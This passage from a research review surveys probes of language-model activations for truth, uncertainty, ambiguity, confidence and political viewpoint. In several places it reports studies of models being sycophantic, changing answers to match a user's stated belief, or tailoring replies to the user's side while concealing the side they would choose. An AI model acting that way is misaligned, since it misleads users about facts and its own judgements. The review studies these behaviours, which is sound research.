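Most of the improvement over the two-class probes therefore seems to come from training with a third label rather than from learning which tokens matter. Token-level learning helps more when researchers do not know where a claim ends. In one example with Llama 3 8B, the difference-in-means probe gave a reading of 0.39 at a statement's full stop, correctly classifying it as false, but 0.95 at the question mark of a follow-up question. When the researchers took the highest score from any token in the sentence, the support vector machine's averages fell to between 0.24 and 0.40, while sAwMIL's barely changed, partly because only sAwMIL had learned to ignore words such as "city" and "of".

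### Are true and false opposites?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the directions for "true" and "false" had a cosine similarity above −1, the value one might expect if a model represented truth and falsehood on a single axis. The difference was especially large with sAwMIL. The effective rank, which would be close to 1 if the directions shared an axis and 2 if they were perpendicular, was 1.93 for sAwMIL and 1.73 for the support vector machine. They conclude that models represent truth and falsehood as related but distinct properties.

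But training each class against the other two can produce this result even when truth lies on a single axis. In the earlier example, true statements were at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and invented ones at (0, −1), so the first number encoded truth and the second encoded familiarity. The difference in means between the true statements and the other two classes is (1.5, 1), and the corresponding direction for false statements is (−1.5, 1). Their cosine similarity is −0.38 rather than −1 because both directions also separate familiar statements from invented ones, which gives them the same familiarity component. The researchers could remove this component and check whether the remaining directions were opposites, as they would be in the example.

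### Steering with the new directions

To test whether models use these directions, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered them just before they completed a statement. After "The city of Riga is in", they added or subtracted a direction and measured the change in the log probability of the correct ending, "Latvia". They compared it with the change for a random ending of the same length:

effect = (change for the correct ending when adding − change when subtracting) − (the same difference for the random ending)

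Suppose that the log probability of "Latvia" changes by 0.5 when the direction is added and by −0.4 when it is subtracted, while the changes for the random ending are 0.2 and −0.1. The difference between adding and subtracting is 0.9 for "Latvia" and 0.3 for the random ending, so the effect is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. To compare language models, the researchers divide this effect by the standard deviation of the variation that their statistical model leaves unexplained. If that standard deviation is 1.5, the normalised effect is 0.4.

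| Direction | Normalised effect | Significant results, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| sAwMIL, "true" | 0.439 | 41 |
| Polarity probe | 0.411 | 40 |
| Support vector machine, "true" | 0.334 | 34 |
| Difference in means | 0.155 | 24 |

These results are for the stronger of two doses. The difference between the top two is small compared with the uncertainty, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.357 to 0.520 and 0.332 to 0.491. The polarity probe steered almost as strongly as sAwMIL, although it transferred much less well between datasets. The measure ignores the sign of the effect, so a direction that made the correct ending less likely when added would count as much as one that made it more likely.

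These tests provide some evidence that models use the truth directions, but none of them steered a model along the direction for "neither", so they provide no evidence that models use this third signal.

### Unfamiliar or unresolved

Unlike the other statements, those that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad labelled "neither" have no known truth value and contain names that the model almost certainly never encountered in training. The researchers sharpened the second difference by leaving out real medicines and diseases whose names did not appear in a collection of widely used texts. "Neither" and "unfamiliar" therefore coincide in the probe's training data, just as truth and wide acceptance do in ordinary sets of uncontroversial statements, so one cannot tell from the labels which of them the probe learned.

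A probe trained on invented nouns also recognised statements about invented cities, so it had not just memorised particular names. The invented names are also not obviously odd, because the researchers built them from real letter sequences. But the invented names in all three datasets are new to the model, so a probe that detected only whether names were familiar would transfer too. Galeone and colleagues' probe, which perfectly separated real from invented entities in a smaller Gemma model, may have detected the same signal.

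This matters because some disputed claims are very familiar. Training text probably contains far more about the minimum wage than about Mâcon, a French town in the city dataset. In the two-number example, a familiar disputed claim might be at (0, 1), with no lean towards true or false. The table gives its score with the difference-in-means direction for each class.

| Statement | Activation | "True" score | "False" score | "Neither" score |
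|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia | (1, 1) | 2.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Staakess is in Marbate | (0, −1) | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Raising the minimum wage reduces employment | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The disputed claim gets the same low "neither" score as the statement about Riga, while "true" and "false" are tied. A three-class probe would then abstain instead of answering "neither". This would not show that the claim is disputed, because the probe also abstains on about an eighth of the true statements about real cities. If models instead represent disputes and missing information in the same way, the claim would be near (0, −1) and the probe would classify it as "neither". The experiments included no disputed claims, so they do not show which possibility is right.

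Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements are stand-ins, and that researchers still need to check whether these statements reflect how models represent unknown, ambiguous or context-dependent facts. They suggest using facts that emerged after a model's training, or texts that reflect human uncertainty. New facts would mostly test missing information again, so texts that reflect uncertainty are closer to disputed claims. Another approach is to train probes to predict a model's uncertainty. Experiments that relabel fictional and invented statements test how much the truth direction depends on how researchers label them.

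Researchers could test whether the "neither" probe detects unfamiliarity, without having to settle a dispute, by using two kinds of statement. Statements about obscure real villages are true or false but unfamiliar, while "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" is about a familiar subject, but nobody knows whether it is true. If the probe responded to the village statements and not to the star statement, it would be detecting unfamiliarity. If it responded to the star statement, it would be worth trying on claims about the minimum wage, but researchers would still need to check whether it could distinguish a question with no evidence from one with plenty of evidence on both sides.

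## Uncertainty, ambiguity and unfamiliarity as separate signals

A model may be unsure whether a small town is in Latvia because its training text barely mentioned the town, or whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even because no text contains the answer. Researchers have built probes meant to tell such cases apart, and others that detect ambiguous questions or predict a model's errors. A disputed claim can involve any of these conditions, so a probe for one of them could easily be mistaken for a detector of disputes.

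### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty is doubt that comes from missing knowledge, so more information could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much a model learns, because the question has several acceptable answers or the outcome is random. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with two prompts about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so a model that is uncertain about it lacks knowledge. "Vänern is" could continue in many ways, and even a perfect model would spread its probability over them.

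The usual measure of this spread is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible answer. An answer with a probability of 1 gives an entropy of 0 bits, and two equally likely answers give 1 bit. Entropy does not show why the model is undecided. A model that gave "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each would have an entropy of 1 bit for every question in this table:

| Question | Why a model might be undecided | What could resolve it |
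|---|---|---|
| Is Mazsalaca in Latvia? | The training text barely mentions this small town | Looking it up |
| Will this coin land on heads? | The outcome is random | Nothing, before the toss |
| Can I take ibuprofen for pain? | The answer depends on the patient | Details about the patient |
| Does raising the minimum wage reduce employment? | The evidence conflicts, and the size of the increase is missing | More research and a more precise question |

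The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what information counts as available. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with the question of whether a coin the user has just flipped landed on heads. No amount of training would help a model answer it, but seeing the coin would. Open scientific questions are similar. A new experiment might show what causes superconductivity in copper compounds, but a larger model trained on the existing papers would still lack that result.

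Whether a claim is disputed depends on what people believe, so it is separate from both kinds of uncertainty. A model could be almost certain that a dispute exists, for example by giving a probability of 0.99 to the claim that economists disagree about the minimum wage. It could be nearly certain that humans are the main cause of recent warming, although large groups of people deny it. It could also be completely uncertain about the location of Mazsalaca, which nobody disputes.

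### Predicting what a larger model knows

To train a probe for epistemic uncertainty, researchers need to know when more knowledge would remove a model's uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a stand-in for that knowledge. If LLaMA 7B's prediction of the next token in a text was uncertain but LLaMA 65B's was nearly certain, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. If both predictions were uncertain, they counted it as "aleatoric-like".

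They selected tokens for which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, which is like choosing among four to eight equally likely tokens. For half of these, the large model's entropy was close to zero, and for the other half it was also between 2 and 3 bits. They made each preceding token equally common in both halves, because otherwise a probe could simply learn that almost anything can follow a full stop. The text came from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so the large model could not have memorised it.

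The table gives the AUROC of linear probes that used only the small model's activations and were all trained on Wikipedia. Pythia is a family of open research models.

| Test text | LLaMA 7B, labels from 30B | LLaMA 7B, labels from 65B | Pythia 1.4B, labels from 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Questions and answers from Stack Exchange | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
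| Computer code | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

The small LLaMA model's own entropy reached only 0.54 on the Wikipedia tokens, so its activations contained information, absent from its output, about the kind of uncertainty. The task was easier than it would be in practice because the researchers left out tokens on which the large model was moderately sure. Including them lowered the accuracy of the probe with labels from the 65B model from 85% to about 75%.

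For disputed claims, the main difficulty is the "aleatoric-like" label, which covers every case where the larger model is also uncertain. Two models trained on the same papers would probably both be uncertain about the cause of superconductivity in copper compounds. The probe should then give that question the same label as the open-ended sentence about Vänern, even if the question has a single correct answer. The same should apply to the number of stars. These are predictions, since the experiments used ordinary text and did not test disputed claims.

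### Copying a supplied answer

Ahdritz and colleagues also devised a test that needs neither a larger model nor a probe. It measures whether a model copies an answer that appears in its prompt:

1. The researchers collect the model's most likely next tokens for a prompt.
2. For each candidate, they build a new prompt from the original text and the candidate, a marker that separates documents, and the original text again.
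3. They measure the model's entropy at the end of each new prompt and keep the lowest value.

If the model lacks a fact, a document that supplies it should make the model much more confident. If many continuations are acceptable, the one that appears in one document is weak evidence about which will appear in the next, so the entropy should stay high.

In an artificial experiment, a small model learned this behaviour from questions whose first digit indicated whether the answer was fixed or drawn at random each time. The model copied supplied answers to questions with fixed answers, even when the supplied answers were wrong, but kept its probabilities near 50% for questions with random answers.

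The test was less successful on real text. For LLaMA 7B, it separated the two kinds of uncertainty with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the original entropy. For LLaMA 30B, the AUROC reached 0.61. On the Pythia models, the test did no better than the original entropy. In one comparison, leaving out the marker between documents lowered the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56.

The copying test could be informative for a disputed claim, such as that raising the minimum wage reduces employment. If the first document asserts this, a model that had learned that documents differ on the question should remain undecided about the second document, while a model that merely lacked an answer should copy the first. But a model trained as an assistant may copy for other reasons. Mistral 7B, for example, changed its answer about Canadian butter when the prompt mentioned the user's belief.

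### Separate directions for separate subjects

Another way to study uncertainty is to predict a model's mistakes. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, gave models questions from 16 datasets on general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. For each dataset and layer, they trained a linear probe to predict from the activations whether the model's next answer would be correct. They call the directions these probes learn uncertainty directions.

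In Llama 3.1 8B, probe accuracy at the best layer ranged from 58% on one set of mathematics problems to 76% on questions about entities, where guessing would score 50%. Most of the directions were nearly perpendicular to each other, and a probe trained on one dataset often did little better than chance on another, but probes for different sets of mathematics problems transferred well to each other. Model size made little difference, with an average accuracy of 67% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 69% for the one with 8 billion. The instruction-tuned version of the larger model averaged 73%.

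Cohen and colleagues conclude that models represent several types of uncertainty. However, their labels record errors, as do those for the similar probes of Azizian and colleagues. Errors can have different causes in different subjects, so some of the directions may not represent doubt.

A model's activations do not always predict its errors better than its output does. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, compared the two on multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.811, compared with 0.809 for the probability of the chosen answer. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.829 and 0.650. These methods all need questions with known answers, so researchers cannot train an error probe directly on an open scientific question.

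### Ambiguous questions

The clearest separation of these signals comes from a study of medical questions. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) took clear questions from three collections and had GPT-4o make each one ambiguous by removing clinical details, replacing specific descriptions with vague ones or introducing mild contradictions. Human reviewers agreed more than 95% of the time that the new questions were fluent, on the same topic as the originals and ambiguous.

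The researchers then trained linear probes to separate the clear questions from the ambiguous ones, using the activation at the last token before the model answered. Across four models and three test sets, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.89 to almost 1. Using the average entropy of the models' answer tokens instead gave an AUROC of only 0.32 to 0.60, and asking the models directly for a score gave 0.44 to 0.83. The probes also transferred between the medical collections, with an AUROC of at least 0.86.

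The probe gave a user's question about treating an itchy rash an ambiguity score of 0.82. The score fell to 0.39 after the user said when the rash appeared, what might have caused it and which symptoms were absent. In a larger test, the researchers simulated this kind of clarification by replacing each question the probe flagged with its clear version. This raised the models' accuracy by an average of 9.5 percentage points.

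The near-perfect separation may overstate how well the models represent ambiguity. GPT-4o wrote every ambiguous question and none of the clear ones, so a probe could succeed partly by detecting GPT-4o's style or the lack of clinical detail. Transfer between the three collections does not rule this out, because GPT-4o rewrote the questions in all of them. A better control would include questions that GPT-4o had reworded without making them ambiguous.

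Even a perfect ambiguity probe would miss many disputes. "Did raising the minimum wage by 10% in 2015 reduce teenage employment in this state within two years?" is much more precise than the usual question, but economists could still disagree about the answer. The medical probe should give it a low ambiguity score. Liu, Li and colleagues point out that their probe assesses only a question's wording, so it would also fail to detect that a clearly worded question rests on false information.

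Ambiguity signals also seem to predict poorly whether a model will answer correctly. Hager and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 trivia questions labelled as ambiguous or unambiguous, then used them to predict whether three models would answer difficult science questions correctly. They compared these with ordinary confidence probes trained on easy questions. Using activations from after the answer, the ambiguity probes had an average AUROC of 0.55 across models and datasets, compared with 0.65 for the confidence probes. Using activations from before the answer, both averaged about 0.53.

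The ambiguity probes did improve the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, in 8 of 12 comparisons. Hager and colleagues attribute this mainly to calibration. The models had answered almost all of the easy questions correctly, so the ordinary probes gave probabilities that were much too high on the hard ones. Lower predictions would improve the Brier score even if they did not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The change of subject from trivia to science may also explain some of the poor transfer. The result is good evidence that an ambiguity probe is a poor substitute for a confidence probe, but weaker evidence that models represent the two properties separately.

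### Truth scores and confidence scores

A truth probe estimates whether a statement is true, while a confidence score measures how strongly a model favours an answer. The two should rank answers similarly when the model is least sure of the answers it gets wrong, but they should differ on popular misconceptions, which a model may repeat confidently.

Cho and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen2-7B. They compared a score based on the model's activations with the probability the model gave to "true" when asked about an answer. On three ordinary question sets, the activation score had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.97 and the probability had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95. On TruthfulQA's misconceptions, the activation score reached 0.93, while the probability fell to 0.48, slightly below chance.

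The activation score may partly reflect how misconceptions in TruthfulQA typically look, because the researchers fitted it to that dataset's own labels and their TruthfulQA probes transferred poorly. The difference on TruthfulQA therefore does not show that the activations contain a general judgement of truth that the model fails to express. Another reason for caution is that, in many of the comparisons in *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), probes beat the model's output because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers, not because they identified more correct answers with high confidence.

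Models' representation of correctness may combine several signals. When Cho and colleagues reduced the activations to different numbers of dimensions, probes for correctness worked best with 2 to 8 and became less accurate with more. They also searched for dimensions whose values they could swap between a correct and an incorrect example to reverse the prediction. This worked best with 1 to 5 dimensions in the five models they tested. They do not know what the individual dimensions represent. One might encode truth and another familiarity or popularity, but nobody has separated them in this way.

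### Confidence as readiness to commit

When a model states how confident it is, the number may reflect something other than its chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this in two stages. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. It then saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". The first stage did not mention the second. Kumaran measured how well the confidence rating predicted each outcome:

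gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

Across eight models and four datasets, reported confidence predicted the later decision much better than it predicted correctness, with an average gap of 0.16. The average gap was close to zero for a measure based on the probability of the chosen answer.

A gap could appear even if reported confidence measured only correctness. Suppose confidence is a rough estimate of correctness, and the model withholds every answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. Confidence would then predict perfectly whether the model answers, but only roughly whether the answer is correct. Kumaran therefore removed the part of reported confidence that the answer probabilities could explain. In the four models without explicit reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model answered (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than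 chance (median AUROC 0.49).

The activations of Google's Gemma 4 31B showed a similar difference. Kumaran trained two linear probes on the activations immediately after the model's answer, before it had seen the prompt for the second stage. One predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, and the other predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Their directions were almost perpendicular (cosine −0.01), although noise in the weaker probe could have contributed. Before the model answered, the same kinds of probe reached 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness, so most of the signal for the decision appeared only once the model had chosen an answer.

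Steering suggested that the model uses this signal. Kumaran took a direction for reported confidence and removed the component it shared with a direction for the answer probabilities. Pushing the activations towards low confidence along the remaining direction made the model withhold more answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) had also found that steering just after an answer changes the confidence a model reports, and that token probabilities do not fully explain that confidence.

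Reported confidence still contains some information about truth, since every model withheld incorrect answers more often than correct ones. But developers often train assistants to avoid taking sides on sensitive subjects, and this training might lead a model to report low confidence in a well-supported claim about climate change. This remains a prediction, because Kumaran used questions with known answers.

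### Familiarity with a subject

Familiar wording does not guarantee that a model will answer correctly. Haller and colleagues found that questions on abstract algebra had a lower perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B than questions on anatomy (8.9 against 10.1), meaning the model found their wording more predictable. Yet it answered only 34% of the algebra questions correctly, compared with 68% for anatomy, and probes were worse at separating true from false answers in algebra (an AUROC of 0.61 against 0.84). Two topics are too few to establish a trend.

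The next table lists what ideal versions of these signals would show for an open scientific question, a partisan factual claim and an obscure fact, with the statements about Riga and the number of stars for comparison. The entries outside the last column are predictions, because none of these studies tested the statements. The predictions for the obscure fact have the best support, because Ahdritz and colleagues observed that the tokens on which only the large model was certain were often names, dates and technical terms.

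| Statement | Kind of uncertainty | Ambiguity | Familiarity | Confidence in an answer | Who disputes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia | Almost none | Low | High | High | Almost nobody |
| Humans are the main cause of recent global warming | Almost none | Low | High | High | Large parts of the public |
| Mazsalaca is in Latvia | Epistemic | Low | Low | Low | Nobody |
| The number of stars in the Milky Way is even | Aleatoric-like | Low | High | Low | Nobody |
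| Magnetic fluctuations cause superconductivity in copper compounds | Aleatoric-like | Low | High | Low | Physicists |

The warming claim has the same predicted signals as the undisputed claim about Riga, and the superconductivity claim has the same predicted signals as the undisputed claim about the stars. If these predictions are right, no combination of the signals can detect disputedness, however accurate each one is. Real signals would not match so exactly. For example, the many denials of human-caused warming in training text might make a model slightly less certain of it than of Riga's location. But a detector that relied on such small differences would also flag undisputed facts that the model was slightly unsure about.

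### The missing probe for disputes

Detecting a dispute would therefore require a signal that tracks what people believe about a claim or how they write about it. Nobody appears to have published a probe that uses a model's activations to detect whether the public or experts disagree about a claim. Kozlowski and colleagues applied probes to controversial statements, but those probes score truth and morality, not controversy.

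*Controversy in Context* (2019) gives some reason to think that such a signal could exist. It describes a classifier that predicts how controversial a concept is from the sentences that mention it. The classifier was about as accurate as more complicated methods that used additional data. Many of the controversial concepts concerned religion, so it may partly have detected religious subjects, but controlling for this reduced its accuracy only slightly. A language model trained on similar sentences could learn the same cues, although the study did not examine a model's activations.

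Several probes detect something close to disagreement:

- *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates examples in which a model does or does not give in to a user on a matter of fact from similar examples about opinions. Linear probes did this with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 in two models. This may reflect a distinction between fact and opinion, or only differences in the subjects and wording of the examples. It would not identify a factual dispute such as the one about superconductivity.
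- *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses probes to look for a user's scepticism about climate change, vaccines or evolution. The target is one user's attitude, which can be sceptical even when hardly anyone else disagrees.
- *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) identifies a direction for whether a model agrees with another model in a conversation. Activations moved back and forth along this direction from turn to turn, although the models rarely changed their stated positions.

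*Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) studies how coherently models represent categories, and includes hate speech because trained annotators often disagree about what counts as hate speech. The study examines the boundary of a whole category, so it does not score whether people dispute a particular claim.

Hedging, the use of words such as "probably" to express caution about a claim, has received more direct attention. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) treats a model's use of such language as a linear feature of its activations. This is the nearest thing to a hedging probe, but it concerns how uncertain a model sounds, not whether a claim is disputed. A writer can describe a dispute without hedging, as in "Physicists disagree about the cause."

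The wording of a hedge can indicate where the doubt lies. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) distinguishes "I am uncertain", which suits a speaker who lacks knowledge, from "It is uncertain", which suits an unsettled question. A probe that separated these two uses would be closer to detecting disputes, although "It is uncertain" also fits the number of stars, which is unknown but not disputed. According to earlier work reviewed in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), models' hedges are also an unreliable guide to their certainty.

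Some researchers have looked for disagreement in models' outputs instead. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) tests whether models can predict how human annotators will divide over a label. If a share p of the annotators chooses the label, the measure of disagreement is p(1 − p), which is 0 when they are unanimous and 0.25 when they are evenly split. This measures disagreement directly, but annotators may also differ because an example is ambiguous or some of them were careless.

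Models' answers also vary more on controversial subjects. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) compared how consistently models answered related questions about subjects that are controversial in the United States, such as euthanasia, and uncontroversial ones, such as national parks. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on the uncontroversial subjects, while GPT-4o was about 17% more consistent. Inconsistency is therefore a weak sign of controversy in some models, and it could equally result from ambiguous questions or missing knowledge.

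## What truth probes report on disputed political and moral claims

Kozlowski and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on how truth probes score disputed claims. They trained probes on uncontroversial facts and everyday actions, then used them to score statements about topics like election integrity, climate change and abortion. The scores depended heavily on whether a one-sentence prompt had told the model to answer as a liberal or a conservative.

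### Three kinds of probe

The ordinary facts came from 1,149 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as places, science and the arts, after a language model had screened out controversial subjects. GPT-5-mini wrote four widely known facts from each article and a slightly changed, false version of each, for a total of 9,192 statements. For example, *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a science fiction film in the true statement and a romantic comedy in the false one. The moral training set had 8,000 first-person descriptions of actions, also in pairs. In one pair, the speaker either tells a supervisor honestly that they are too sick to work or lies about being sick to avoid a shift.

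The main model was Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model would begin its reply. They trained three kinds of probe for truth and the same three for morality:

- The linear probe is a logistic regression on all 4,096 numbers in the activation.
- The sparse-autoencoder probe uses only eight features, which the researchers selected from a sparse autoencoder.
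- The word probe compares the activation with the model's representations of words that the researchers chose by hand, such as "true", "accurate" and "mistaken". Training decides how much each word counts, but cannot make resemblance to "accurate" lower the score.

The word probe addresses the concern that a learned probe might detect some accidental difference between true and false statements. It is less useful for distinguishing truth from agreement, because people also call opinions they agree with "correct" or "valid".

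The truth probes were 94 to 99% accurate on ordinary statements held out of training, and the morality probes were about 99% accurate. Accuracy stayed high when the model adopted a political persona, except that the sparse-autoencoder truth probe fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

### Disputed claims without a persona

The disputed set contained 360 factual claims on 12 topics and 300 actions on 30 topics. The researchers expected liberals to endorse half of each group and conservatives the other half. With no persona, the linear probe gave the liberal claims a median reading of 86%, and the sparse-autoencoder probe gave them 68%. The morality probes classified nearly all the liberal actions as acceptable. When the researchers asked the model about the statements, it also tended to endorse the liberal ones and challenge the conservative ones.

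These readings alone do not show a political bias, because the set includes settled claims, such as those about warming and the 2020 election, on which liberals are more likely to agree with the evidence. A median over all 180 liberal claims combines these with any claims on which the evidence is unsettled, so it cannot show how much of the lean is due to accuracy.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, examined a similar lean topic by topic. They trained whole models, rather than probes, to score true statements above false ones, using three sizes of Pythia model and four collections of facts from which they had removed the few political items. They used the trained models to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements written by GPT-3.5. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and collection,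 the left-leaning statements scored higher on average.

The table adds two coefficients from their regression to estimate the difference for particular topics. A positive number means that right-leaning statements scored higher.

| Topic | Right-leaning minus left-leaning |
|---|---|
| Death penalty | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Minimum wage | −0.01 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 |
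| Labour unions | −0.23 |

The lean on climate change could reflect the evidence. That explanation works less well for labour unions and the death penalty, because political statements about them often concern what governments should do, a question the training facts did not answer. The leans on these two topics also go in opposite directions, so training for truth did not produce a uniform preference for one party. Fulay and colleagues checked whether word patterns in the training facts could explain the leans, and found this plausible for only one of the four collections. They leave the cause open. The models may have already learned from their original training text to associate some political positions with factual writing.

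Another possible source is the opinions that assistants acquire from developers' training. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) compared seven instruction-tuned models in 14 languages and found that the larger ones leaned further towards libertarian-left positions. If a truth probe detected what an assistant would normally say, it would therefore tend to favour liberal claims too.

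### Disputed claims under a persona

Kozlowski and colleagues created the personas with the prompts "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" and "Respond as an American conservative Republican", and did not retrain the probes. Under the liberal persona, the median reading for liberal factual claims rose from 86% to 98% with the linear probe and from 68% to 75% with the sparse-autoencoder probe. Under the conservative persona, that median was well below 50% with all three probes.

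Conservative factual claims scored much higher under the conservative persona than under the liberal one, but many still counted as false even then. This matches the model's answers, because it rarely denied climate change even when told to respond as a conservative.

The moral readings changed more completely. For actions that conservatives were expected to accept, depending on the probe, the median reading for "acceptable" was 3–21% under the liberal persona and 67–97% under the conservative one. Philosophers disagree about whether such judgements can be true at all, so we have no agreed labels for checking which persona's readings are right.

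A morality probe may also measure several things at once. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models represent moral concerns along several distinct directions instead of a single scale of harm. A probe trained on everyday actions, such as lying at work, would learn whichever mixture of concerns decides those cases. Disputes about abortion or gun ownership may depend on a different mixture, so 99% accuracy on everyday actions is weak evidence about what the probe measures in those disputes.

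### How a persona changes the score

The simplest explanation would be that a persona adds the same list of numbers, p, to every activation. The probe's score would then be:

new score = (h + p) · w + b = old score + p · w

The added amount, p · w, is the same for every statement. If switching from the conservative to the liberal persona raised one claim's reading from 30% to 90%, it would also raise another's from 10% to 70%. But the switch raised the readings of liberal claims and lowered those of conservative claims, so the persona's effect must depend on a statement's political content.

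Kozlowski and colleagues found a similar change in how the model represents single words. They built one direction from pairs such as "liberal" and "conservative", another from pairs such as "good" and "bad", and measured where 9,493 common words fell along each. Without a persona, the two positions were unrelated (r = 0.02). Words nearer "liberal" tended to be nearer "good" under the liberal persona (r = 0.75), as did words nearer "conservative" under the conservative persona (r = 0.79). Across 33 such directions, the differences between the personas resembled those between simple word models trained separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The correlation averaged 0.64 over eight language models.

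The researchers also applied the linear and word probes to all eight models, which had 4 to 70 billion parameters. The gaps between personas were close to zero in the early layers and appeared about halfway through the layers. In one case, the linear truth probe's scores for conservative claims in Gemma 3 4B changed significantly in the unexpected direction.

These results seem to conflict with those of Sturgeon and colleagues. When they prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin, it took on the character every time, but their truth probe still scored the false beliefs of the period close to other falsehoods. One explanation is that modern evidence has shown those beliefs to be false, while many of the political claims are open or depend on values. In Kozlowski and colleagues' study, the classifications of ordinary facts, which also have settled answers, stayed the same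 under both personas.

The choice of token may also matter. Sturgeon and colleagues used the activation at the end of the statement, while Kozlowski and colleagues used the one at the end of the whole prompt, where the effects of a persona are largest and the model may already be preparing its answer. When Kozlowski and colleagues averaged their word representations over all the tokens after the system prompt, the differences between personas were about half as large. A truth probe applied at the end of a disputed claim might therefore show smaller changes.

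### The side a model picks when it has to choose

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, made models pick a side instead of assigning one with a persona prompt. They then tested whether a probe could recover that choice when the models were doing something else. They used 220 questions that they consider to have no correct answer, on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software engineering and the authority of AI systems. One was whether governments should cancel student debt. Each question came with two opposing statements.

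Pradhan and colleagues asked each of six models every question six times and told it to choose a side. They counted the side it chose more often as its own, but point out that this records how a model behaves when forced to choose, which need not be a belief. In new conversations, they then asked the model to argue for a given side, to help a user think through a question while leaning towards one side, or to advise a user who had to make the decision personally.

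Two other language models scored the replies from −4 to 4, with positive scores for replies that supported the model's own side. Let s₁ be the score when the user leans towards the model's side, and s₂ the score when the user leans the other way. Two averages separate the model's influence from the user's:

own influence = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

user influence = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

When users asked for help thinking through policy questions, the user's side influenced Ministral 14B's replies far more than the model's own side did (user influence 3.04, own influence 0.30). The replies averaged 3.3 points in favour of the model's side when the user shared it, and 2.7 points in favour of the other side when the user did not. Someone reading only these replies could hardly tell which side the model would choose.

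Pradhan and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from before the reply to predict whether the user's side matched the model's. On policy questions, the probe for Ministral was 88% accurate, compared with a baseline of 53%. Probes also did well above chance in the other two models whose activations were available, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B. The researchers kept all the statements about a question in the same set, either training or test, so the probes could not succeed by memorising the model's choice on that question.

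The probes transferred between tasks. A probe trained while the model argued for an assigned side also worked when the model was helping or advising a user, and the directions learned in the three tasks were similar. Probes trained on four subjects also worked on the fifth, though the directions for different subjects were not closely aligned.

Steering suggested that the models use this information when they help users. Pradhan and colleagues pushed the activations away from agreement with the model's own side. Qwen's replies went from an average of 1.29 points in favour of its own side to 1.76 points against it. Ministral's replies also reversed, but about half became garbled. At half strength, 96% stayed fluent and still moved in the same direction. Muse's replies hardly changed. Equally strong pushes in a random direction had little effect on any model.

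Removing the direction also left the replies unchanged, perhaps because the models represent the same information elsewhere. Steering along the direction had almost no effect when the task was to argue for an assigned side, so the models seem to use the information in some tasks but not others.

These probes learned from the models' own choices, so their success does not show that a truth probe detects a model's opinions. Even the probes trained on choices may not detect opinions specific to each model. If most models choose the side that educated writers favour, or the more cautious of two statements, a probe could learn that shared pattern. Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may partly track a general assistant persona. Questions on which two models choose opposite sides would be a useful test, because a probe that detects a model's own opinion should follow that model's choice.

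The study also shows why a neutral answer is poor evidence that a model favours neither side. Muse and Claude Sonnet 5 both declined to reach a verdict in about 88% of their replies about policy. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%.

### Directions for political viewpoint

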